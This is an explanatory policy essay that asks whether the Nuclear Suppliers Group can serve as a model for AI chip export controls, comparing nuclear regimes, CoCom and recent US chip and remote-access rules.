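# Critiques of the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a Model for AI Chip Export Controls

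## What is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and why is it proposed as a model for AI chips?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a voluntary group of 48 governments whose countries supply nuclear material, equipment and technology. They set export conditions for these goods by consensus, and each government applies the conditions through its own law. The aim is to keep civilian nuclear trade going without helping more states build nuclear weapons.

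Since about 2024, several writers on AI policy have looked to nuclear export controls as a model for governing AI chips, the processors that developers use to train and run AI models. A few firms in a few allied countries make the best of these chips and the machines that print them. If those countries agreed on who may buy them and on what terms, they could influence who can build the most powerful AI. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is an obvious model, though it does less than its reputation suggests, since it has no inspectors and issues no licences.

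### Origins and rules

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, publishes the official history of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). It refers only to a test by "a non-nuclear-weapon State", but the Pakistani newspaper Dawn names India in its explainer, *What you need to know about the Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

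Seven governments responded by meeting in London in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, an overview from a Washington non-proliferation organisation, dates the first meeting to November. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, already required its parties to sell nuclear goods only under "safeguards", the IAEA's system of material accounts and inspections. But some suppliers, including France, had not joined the treaty, and the London meetings included them. The group published its guidelines in 1978 and was then inactive until 1991.

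Iraq's secret weapons programme revived the NSG. Although Iraq belonged to the NPT, it bought industrial goods that were not on the NSG's list and used them to make items that were. At a meeting in Warsaw in 1992, the members added a second list to cover such goods.

The original list is called the "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards. It covers goods specially designed or prepared for nuclear use, such as reactors, enrichment plants and nuclear fuel. Since 1992, a state without nuclear weapons has had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, not just on the imported item, before it can buy these goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) also require the buyer's government to give a formal assurance that the goods will not be used in a nuclear explosive, and anyone who later receives them must give the same assurance.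 For enrichment technology, suppliers should also seek a binding promise that the plant will never enrich uranium beyond 20 percent.

In 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a dual-use list, which covers goods with both industrial and nuclear uses, such as machine tools, furnaces and vibration-test equipment. Its entries set narrow technical thresholds. According to the group's published FAQ, members considering a new entry ask whether proliferators have sought the item, whether it can be controlled, how many suppliers exist and how large the non-nuclear market is. A "catch-all" rule from 2004 extends licensing to unlisted goods if the buyer may intend them for a nuclear explosive.

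Any change to the guidelines requires unanimous consent. The group has no founding treaty, secretariat or budget (Japan's mission in Vienna handles the paperwork), and NTI notes that it has no formal means of enforcing compliance. Members can also agree to make exceptions to the rules. In 2008 they exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, from the group's central condition. They allowed nuclear sales to India's safeguarded civilian facilities although India remained outside the NPT. In return, India had separated its civilian plants from its military ones and promised, among other things, to continue its moratorium on testing.

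### One export request

Suppose an American firm wants to sell a computer-controlled machine tool, accurate enough to fall under the NSG's dual-use list, to a turbine manufacturer in a country that neither belongs to the NSG nor follows its guidelines. The firm needs a licence from the Commerce Department, which applies the dual-use rules in the United States, as NRC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* explains. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this work, and it also writes and enforces American chip controls.

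Officials then weigh the factors in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023). They consider whether the buyer's country has joined the NPT and accepted safeguards, whether a turbine maker plausibly needs a tool this precise, whether the buyer has ever procured goods covertly, and whether weak border controls could let the tool reach someone else. The buyer has to state where and how it will use the tool, and promise that neither the tool nor any copy of it will be used for a nuclear explosive or a fuel plant outside safeguards. The United States should also obtain a promise that nobody will resell the tool to a third country without American consent.

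BIS must also check whether another member has turned the buyer down, since members notify the group when they refuse a dual-use export. If Japan had refused this buyer, the United States would have to consult Japan before approving the sale. The NSG's rule against undercutting requires only this consultation, so the United States could still issue the licence afterwards. If BIS refuses instead, it notifies the group, and Germany or Switzerland would then have to consult the United States before approving the sale to the same buyer.

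Each government decides on the application alone, without a vote by the group, and may be stricter than the guidelines. Six years after China joined the NSG, for example, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) set a policy of extended review or denial for exports to China that would contribute directly and significantly to nuclear weapons.

All of this depends on governments sending the notices. In 2002 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined the NSG and related export control groups and found that members shared licensing information late and incompletely. The United States had failed to report 27 denials of export licenses for goods on the list of the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological materials. That finding is old, but any system has this weakness if members learn of a refusal only when the refusing government reports it.

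### Chip controls today

Controls on AI chips developed largely outside these groups. The United States has restricted sales of advanced semiconductors to China since 2018, often going beyond what the multilateral groups had agreed, according to a June 2026 analysis by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Controls introduced in October 2022 greatly broadened the policy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes their main aim as stopping China from buying or building high-end data-centre chips. US rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods that foreign firms make with American technology.

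The United States cannot control the supply of AI chips alone. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns, and Japan supplies other chipmaking equipment and materials. Taiwan's TSMC fabricated about 90 percent of advanced AI chips in 2024, according to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024), and South Korea's Samsung was one of its two serious competitors. These countries' governments have joined parts of the American policy, which Belfield attributes to shared worry about China and to alliance politics. According to SIPRI, the Trump administration has kept or expanded the earlier controls while also using export controls as leverage in trade talks with China. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, proposes working with partner countries to apply US restrictions to their own exports of chipmaking equipment.

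### The case for the comparison

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, or "compute". Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they have been released or leaked. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects, so officials can count, trace and withhold them. Compute also matters a great deal to how well a model performs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute that goes into a model and its performance on standard benchmarks.

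The supply of AI chips looks easier to control than that of nuclear goods because it is more concentrated. Belfield points out that each of the dual-use goods on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. Those firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield adds that chips are hard to stockpile usefully because each generation becomes outdated within a few years, so a buyer who loses access falls behind even with a large stockpile.

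The best argument for the NSG over other nuclear institutions is procedural. A supplier that refuses a sale on its own loses the revenue and prevents nothing if a competitor fills the order. The NSG's denial notices and duty to consult address this problem without a treaty or an inspectorate. Seven governments from both sides of the Cold War started the group and published common rules within three years. Five chip-supplying governments, all friendly to one another, might reasonably hope to move faster.

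The fullest comparison between chips and uranium is in a 2024 paper on compute governance that Belfield co-wrote, and Belfield reprints its diagram. The diagram shows miners extracting ore, processors turning it into yellowcake, and enrichment plants turning that into low- or high-enriched uranium. Alongside this, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Both sequences are slow and expensive, and both could be monitored. The paper concedes that the match is looser than the diagram implies. A chip is closer to a centrifuge than to the uranium being refined, and the data centre is closer to the enrichment plant. This helps the case for a suppliers' group, since the NSG controls equipment as well as material. But the paper cites the NSG only for the number of manufacturers, and focuses mainly on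 nuclear accounting and inspection.

### Which nuclear model, and against whom?

The proposals borrow from different institutions, and they disagree about who should go without chips.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", and they name the NSG and the Australia Group as precedents. Sellers would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Enforcement officers would visit data centres, aided by tamper-evident cameras, and firmware could disable a chip that had crossed a forbidden border. Much of this is closer to IAEA inspection than to the NSG's work. The controls target "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. Hendrycks and colleagues treat China partly as a destination for smuggled chips, but also as a potential partner in securing them. They suggest that if the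 United States guards its chips like fissile material, China may come to do the same, much as Washington once helped Russia secure its loose uranium.

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes that a bloc of democracies regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits widely, and use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting them. O'Keefe takes loose inspiration from the NPT and the IAEA but does not use the NSG as a model. The scheme, O'Keefe says, could at first resemble a new version of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. O'Keefe calls the analogy between chips and highly enriched uranium "imperfect", most obviously because chips have far more harmless uses, and doubts that anyone can simply copy the nuclear apparatus.

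Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", explicitly an NPT for chips, and an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Members would export large quantities of top-end chips only to states that the agency had found compliant with its safeguards. The first step would be a chip registry, which could rely on reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Apart from the manufacturer count, Belfield mentions the NSG only in a footnote, in a list with CoCom and several others. Yet the core mechanism looks a lot like the NSG's 1992 rule, under which a state receives nuclear goods once it has opened its whole nuclear programme to inspection. A state refused chips could gain access later by complying with the safeguards, which Belfield considers an advantage over the present controls.

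Only Hendrycks and colleagues cite the NSG itself as a precedent, and they do so briefly. The choice of precedent matters because the institutions had different purposes. CoCom worked largely in secret and targeted the Soviet Union and its close allies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* explains, whereas the later groups operated openly, admitted a wider range of states and did not target specific countries. Almost any buyer could in principle meet the NSG's conditions. Current US chip policy names its main target, so an advocate who cites the NSG to support it is relying on the reputation of a different kind of institution.

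### Copying an institution and learning from one

Critics often object to such proposals that AI is too unlike nuclear technology for the comparison to be worth making. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI and finds that this objection overlooks much of what those works use the comparison for. Transferring a policy directly does require close similarity between the two fields. But many authors use the nuclear case to get concepts for describing rivalry, to learn what failed, or to make ambitious ideas discussable, and a rough likeness is enough for those purposes. On this view, it is useful even to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

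This is a fair defence of the literature, but a weaker defence of proposals for governments to found an NSG for chips. Those proposals are policy transfer and have to pass the harder test. Governments could also borrow a single procedure, such as denial notices. The two fields would then have to be alike only in the ways that procedure depends on.

### What a suppliers' group needs

The NSG's rules and history suggest what those respects are. Members must be able to identify the item, so that licensing officers in Tokyo and The Hague agree on whether a given machine is controlled. Iraq's nuclear programme showed that the list must also cover goods that do the job just as well. Finally, there must be no good source outside the group. NSG members consider the number of suppliers before they list anything, since refusing a sale achieves little if the buyer can get the item elsewhere or make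 it at home.

The group's members have to keep agreeing on which buyers are dangerous. Any member can block a change because the group decides by consensus. Each government enforces the rules through its own national law, so a government that stops believing in them can quietly stop applying them.

Finally, the cost to exporters has to be tolerable. Nuclear exporters have given up only a small part of their trade under the NSG. By the group's own account in the IAEA circular, its members have refused listed goods to few parties to the NPT, and nearly all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. A chip group that refused exports to China would cost chip exporters one of their largest markets.

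## Can AI chips be controlled as nuclear material is?

A suppliers' group works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, calls the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials" and argues that no AI input is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smuggling, future competitors and more efficient algorithms all weaken the suppliers' control.

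The commentary adds two more differences. First, AI is general-purpose, whereas the bomb overshadows every other use of nuclear technology, which supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy. Second, AI's strategic value rises gradually with performance, so acquiring an old AI model does not change a country's position in the world the way acquiring even one old, crude nuclear weapon does.

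The commentary mainly criticizes the idea of an IAEA for AI. But its description of a cartel fits the NSG better, since the IAEA does not control exports. Anyone proposing a suppliers' group for chips therefore has to answer all of these objections.

### How excludable are chips?

Uranium ore is fairly common and plutonium is made in reactors, so the commentary is not quite right to trace the scarcity of nuclear inputs to "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". The plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium from spent fuel are scarce, partly because suppliers refuse to sell them. Pakistan and North Korea got their bomb material anyway. Nuclear goods are excludable only to a degree, and largely because governments have worked for fifty years to restrict them, so it would be unfair to hold chips to a higher standard.

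In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that compute is a good target for regulation partly because it is excludable. It is also detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of power-hungry machines, and quantifiable, because engineers can count operations. But Ansari is much less confident about the present controls. They depend on officials being able to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, notice when it is passed on through a third country, and stop a barred buyer from renting equivalent chips or pooling weaker ones. In Ansari's view, the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

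Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Washington think tank CNAS in 2025, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The figure is old now, but the range was so wide because nobody was keeping track of the chips, whereas IAEA inspectors try to detect the loss of a few kilograms of plutonium.

A more recent case suggests that the sums are large. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). That would buy about 380,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip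 of 2023, at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each. Only some of the chips may have reached China, and the deals may have covered newer, more expensive models, so this estimate gives a rough idea of the size of one intermediary's business but little indication of how much it diverted.

Such leaks may only show that governments have never tried to account for chips, though the commentary treats the leaks as proof that chips cannot be controlled. Until something like Belfield's chip registry exists, governments can control who gets chips when they leave the factory but have much less control afterwards.

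### Licensing a mass market

Nvidia's data-centre business alone had revenue of about $115 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and the market has grown since. Its customers use the chips for many purposes, including web search, advertising, drug research, weather forecasting and chatbots. Trade in weapons-usable nuclear material is tiny by comparison, mostly small shipments of highly enriched uranium for research reactors and medical isotope production, plus some plutonium in reactor fuel. Officials can treat each of those shipments as exceptional, but doing the same for every sale of AI chips would hold up a large part of the world's computing industry.

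Chips also don't fit well into either of the NSG's two lists. The trigger list is for specially designed goods, and no chip is specially designed for training dangerous models. The same H200, a later and faster relative of the H100, can recommend videos or train a language model. That leaves the dual-use list, but a large civilian market counts against adding an item to it, and nearly all AI chips are sold for harmless uses.

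The best approach is to control AI chips only in large quantities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a halt to the most advanced AI development. It argues that governments could verify the halt because frontier AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. A hospital with eight chips is not a concern, and few buyers order ten thousand. Licensing officers could exempt small orders and focus on large ones, provided they could tell when several small buyers were acting for one large buyer.

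Because AI chips are general-purpose, a group to control their export would be harder to run, though still possible, and could not copy the NSG's method of listing an item and licensing each sale. It would have to limit how much compute a buyer may hold, whereas the NSG's dual-use thresholds apply to individual machines.

### Does a small leak matter?

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, and for highly enriched uranium it is the amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. If that much goes missing, a country without nuclear weapons may get its first weapon.

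If a country already had computing power equal to a million H200s, a smuggled shipment of 10,000 more would add only 1 percent. Its developers could train slightly larger models or finish slightly sooner. If AI's value is continuous, as AI Frontiers maintains, a chip group could fail quite often and still do most of its job, whereas the NSG could not. The commentary's premise therefore supports the proposal it criticizes.

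How much a shipment of chips helps depends on who receives it. A shipment of 10,000 H200s would transform what a terrorist group or a small state with no compute of its own could do, and these are the actors Hendrycks and colleagues most want to keep from getting chips. Similarly, 8 kilograms of plutonium would mean little to a country that already has hundreds of warheads. The view that nuclear capability is all-or-nothing while AI capability is gradual therefore comes partly from comparing newcomers in the nuclear case with established powers in the AI case.

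It also depends on the size of the leak. In the imaginary country, Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips would come to 14 percent of national compute in a single year, if the chips were as powerful as H200s. It also exceeds the 100,000 chips in Elon Musk's xAI data centre, Colossus, when it opened in 2024 as one of the largest AI clusters in the world. Smuggled chips go to many different buyers, so the estimate does not imply a single hidden cluster of that size. Still, leakage on that scale is hard to call tolerable if the purpose of the controls is to keep China behind.

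AI Frontiers allows for one exception to continuous value. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, though the commentary considers the idea ambiguous and unproven. Scher and colleagues fear that superintelligence would cause human extinction, whoever built it, so they allow for very little leakage. They would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A chip group would have to agree on what it was trying to prevent before it could decide how much leakage to accept, and proposals for such a group differ on what it should prevent.

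### Thresholds that go out of date

The IAEA has kept its "significant quantities", the approximate amounts of nuclear material needed to make a bomb, for decades, although some physicists think them too high. The physics of a bomb does not change. No manufacturer can redesign plutonium to fall below a threshold, whereas chip makers can redesign their products to do so and have a strong commercial incentive to.

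A central threshold in American export rules is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold. The same calculation gives very different results for three later Nvidia chips.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Percentage of the 4,800 line |
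| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 104 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 330 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 49 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 330 |

The H800 was legal to sell to China for about a year, even though its TPP was more than three times the limit. The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia cut the H100's interconnect speed to 400 and sold the result in China as the H800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a review of the Biden-era controls, concludes that BIS put too much weight on interconnect speed and failed to foresee how easily companies could get around that threshold. BIS also underestimated how far developers could get by using large numbers of weaker chips.

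The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the 2022 rule. It dropped interconnect speed as a test, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* explains, and so brought the H800 under control. Nvidia then designed the H20, at about half the limit on total processing performance (TPP). But the H20 moves data in and out of memory faster than an H100, which suits it to running trained models, and TPP doesn't account for memory. The US government required licences for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to grant them.

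The United States has adopted a policy of selling H200s to China, even though they exceed the export control threshold. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, this policy creates ambiguity and makes enforcement harder.

When the 2023 revision came out, CNAS (2023) predicted that export controls would remain "a moving target", and the Bureau of Industry and Security did keep changing them. It corrected the new rules in 2024, issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that December, and six weeks later added checks for chip foundries in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

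A body that decides by consensus, as the NSG does, would struggle to keep up with new AI chips. NSG members began a full review of their control lists in 2010 and finished it in 2013, making 54 amendments. Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips every year or two. A three-year review of chip thresholds would have begun before the H800 existed and ended after the H20 had replaced it.

The group could get around the problem by agreeing once on a formula, such as a fixed fraction of the performance of the best chip on sale, and leaving technical staff to update the threshold. If the common list were only a minimum, as the NSG's is, the United States could also keep revising its own rules while other countries caught up. But until they did, firms in those countries could sell whatever the old list still permitted, which is the undercutting that a suppliers' group exists to prevent.

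BIS can withdraw a rule about as quickly as it can write one, so its rules are easier to trade away than a list that changes only by consensus. It has already used its Affiliates Rule in trade diplomacy. The rule applies the restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own at least half of. BIS suspended it during the trade truce with China and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026). Any allies that had changed their own laws to match the rule would have had reason to complain.

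### Renting instead of buying

A company in Shanghai can rent time on AI chips in a Malaysian data centre, send its data and code over the internet, and receive the trained model back as a file. Nothing physical crosses China's border, so a system that licenses shipments does not cover the rental.

The nearest nuclear equivalent to renting compute would be buying electricity from a neighbouring country's reactor. The customer gets power but no nuclear fuel, and suppliers have no reason to object, since nobody can make a bomb from electricity. Rented compute is different because its product, the trained model, is what the controls are supposed to deny. The NSG's rules for transfers of goods and technology therefore offer little guidance on rented compute.

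BIS said in a January 2009 opinion that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Even after the chip controls began, Chinese firms could often rent access to chips they could not buy. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over foreigners' remote access to controlled items, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill's aim but finds the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow.

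The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then acted without waiting for the Senate. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides a "significant volume" of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If an overseas data centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator must get a licence then. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to apply for and obtain one.

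The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat to national security. But the chips are general-purpose, so somebody has to check that a customer who rents them for recommendations is not training a frontier model. Ansari reports that classifiers can identify AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95 percent accuracy when the data centre cooperates. Researchers have not systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Recommender systems are also a form of AI, so telling them apart from frontier models may require a finer distinction than the classifiers learned to make.

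The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt there if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud firm in Malaysia therefore avoids a licence requirement that its Malaysian competitor faces. This preference may help with enforcement, but it would be awkward to ask other suppliers to adopt it.

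BIS sets a "significant volume" at 12 million TPP, added up across a data centre or several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). That is about 760 H200s, which could perform at most 750,000 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At half that rate, a customer would need roughly four months to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations by Scher and colleagues' figures. Chips at the limit are far too few for the largest modern training runs, but they could train a model that was near the frontier in early 2025. The limit is nearly fifty times the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues propose, and compute has no agreed equivalent of the "significant quantity" used for nuclear material.

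China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted with the rule (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Two days later, on the day the rule took effect, Presidents Trump and Xi held a friendly meeting in Shenzhen that left the dispute over chips unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, before the public comment period closes on 19 January and before existing data centres need their licences. Given what happened to the Affiliates Rule, this rule may well become part of the bargaining too.

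Renting does give the supplier one great advantage, the power to cut off a customer in minutes, whereas a seller cannot easily recover plutonium or chips after delivery. Data centres also already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and in what configuration, because they need this information for billing. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now. On this view, governments that worry about China should prefer Chinese firms to rent chips abroad rather than own them at home.

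The argument is good during training. A run that lasts four months gives the data centre's operator time to notice it and ask questions. Afterwards the customer can keep the model as a file, so cutting off access stops the customer from training another model there but doesn't take away the finished one. The customer would still need chips to run the model for large numbers of people, but those chips can be somewhere else.

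Each provider can also monitor only its own business. Ansari points out that a customer refused by one provider can spread its work across several others, or across several countries. The NSG's denial notices address almost exactly this problem. A chip group could use them for large cloud customers, with governments collecting refusals from the data centres on their territory. This would only work if the group included the countries that host the data centres, such as Malaysia and Singapore, as well as the handful that make the chips.

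## Who would belong to the group, and would its members hold together?

Chips are easier to control than nuclear goods in one respect, because far fewer firms make them. Every good on the NSG's dual-use list has at least six manufacturers, by the count that Belfield cites, whereas only one firm performs some of the steps in making an AI chip.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scores these steps on the index that antitrust authorities use for market concentration. The index adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. A nuclear good with six makers of equal size would score about 1,670, though the true figure may be higher because the makers' shares may be unequal. EUV machines score 10,000, and advanced packaging, which joins processor and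 memory into a working AI chip, scores 8,100.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share of world supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Leading-edge chip fabrication | Taiwan, chiefly TSMC | 92% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% |
| AI chips | Nvidia (United States) | 86% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | 50%, 33% and 18% |

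The first four figures are Akimitsu's. The figure for Taiwanese fabrication comes from a 2021 source, but TSMC's position has hardly weakened since. Its share of all contract chipmaking, including older chips, reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

The memory shares are revenue estimates for the same quarter from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026), and they add up to 101 percent because of rounding. Three months earlier, SK hynix had 58 percent and Samsung had 21. The lead can shrink quickly, but this matters less to a suppliers' group than which government issues the export licences, and most of the share moved between two firms under the same government.

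### One supplier or several

Critics point out that with so few suppliers, each one holds a veto. But a single willing seller can break any embargo, and having fewer suppliers means fewer possible defectors. The steps in chipmaking also depend on one another, so a buyer who gets everything except the EUV machine still can't use EUV to print the finest chips.

The NSG's procedures are of little use when only one firm makes a product. If the Netherlands refuses to sell an EUV machine, there is no other supplier for a denial notice to warn. The procedures would help with goods that several countries make. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* cites a 2022 observation by ASML's chief executive that Chinese customers could find alternatives to some American tools in Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore. It also describes Project 909, a Chinese chipmaking programme of the 1990s,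 to which Japanese, Dutch and German firms sold sensitive equipment before American regulators had finished discussing their own companies' licence applications. The case for an NSG for chips is therefore strongest for the less concentrated parts of the supply chain, which advocates mention least.

Concentration also gives individual companies great weight. SK hynix's chairman said of leaving the Chinese market, "We won't be able to recover." When Washington criticised ASML for filling Chinese orders for its older deep ultraviolet machines, the Dutch government said it would not get involved. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) give both examples in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the Texas National Security Review. They also expect the leverage from chokepoints to fade, because chokepoints work best before the target has had time to adapt.

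### China as a member and as the target

China has belonged to the NSG since 2004. It could join because the group's central condition concerns the buyer's safeguards, regardless of the buyer's alliances. The US chip rules of October 2022, by contrast, barred sales of high-end AI chips to any entity operating in China, and no inspection or promise by the Chinese government would have lifted the ban. A group that decides by consensus could not adopt such a rule if China were a member.

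Leaving China out would not be enough, as the Wassenaar Arrangement shows. This export control group for conventional arms and dual-use goods has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Its founding document states that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states", as CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (2025) points out. Adding an item to its control list can take up to three years even when members cooperate. Russia has vetoed updates to the list since 2022, according to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* (2026). Each member also decides for itself whom to refuse, so the listing of EUV machines does not by itself oblige any member to withhold them from China. Taiwan, where most leading-edge chips are made, is not a member.

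The right membership depends on what the group is for. If the aim is to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states, as Hendrycks and colleagues want, China should be a member, because it makes its own AI chips and could otherwise supply buyers that other countries refuse. A group meant to hold China back should instead be made up of America's allies, and would resemble CoCom.

### What happened to CoCom

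The United States and its allies set up CoCom in 1949 and disbanded it in 1994. Its members, eventually 17 of them, met in Paris to agree on what to withhold from the Soviet bloc. They never based it on a treaty, partly because several governments did not want to advertise that they were discriminating against Soviet trade.

Lind and Mastanduno find that a short control list tends to grow. Soviet civilian industry also served the army, so almost any useful technology seemed to have military uses. American presidents used the controls to punish conduct that had little to do with technology, such as the trial of a dissident. Members of Congress attacked any decision that looked lenient, and in the 1980s the Pentagon still insisted on controlling personal computers sold in ordinary shops. American chip rules have also grown already. They covered processors and chipmaking tools in 2022, and many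 more tools and high-bandwidth memory were added in 2024.

The Soviet Union also obtained Western technology despite CoCom, both by theft and through sales by allied firms. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers were stealing foreign technology, and the US Defense Department calculated that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk in a decade from 10–12 years to 4–6. Japan's Toshiba Machine at first turned down Soviet requests for advanced milling machines, but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling similar ones. As a result, the Soviet navy got quieter submarine propellers. The NSG's duty to consult would not have prevented these sales, since France knew the rules and justified its sales partly by saying that CoCom "did not work very well".

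The worst quarrels began when Washington tried to make its allies comply. After Poland's government declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union. It also applied them to European companies, while Europeans were building a pipeline with the Soviets. European governments told their firms to ignore the embargo and honour their contracts.

Lind and Mastanduno think a coalition against China would be harder to hold together than CoCom was. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China also poses no threat to the Netherlands comparable to the one West Germany faced from the Soviet army on its border.

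But their evidence also allows a more favorable view of CoCom. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that the restrictions on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Mountain was not a neutral judge, but the economist Philip Hanson also thought that the embargo "probably" constrained Soviet military development. That might be enough for anyone who wants export controls to provide a lead of a few years in AI. Lind and Mastanduno reply that the Soviet Union fell behind mostly because its economy failed to use the technology it obtained, and that China does not have this problem.

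### The case for a new CoCom

The Just Security article proposes a "CoCom 2.0" of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. The group would control chipmaking equipment first and more of the supply chain later. Common rules would put the members' toolmakers on an equal footing. Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would no longer have to compete with Chinese firms for ASML's deep ultraviolet machines.

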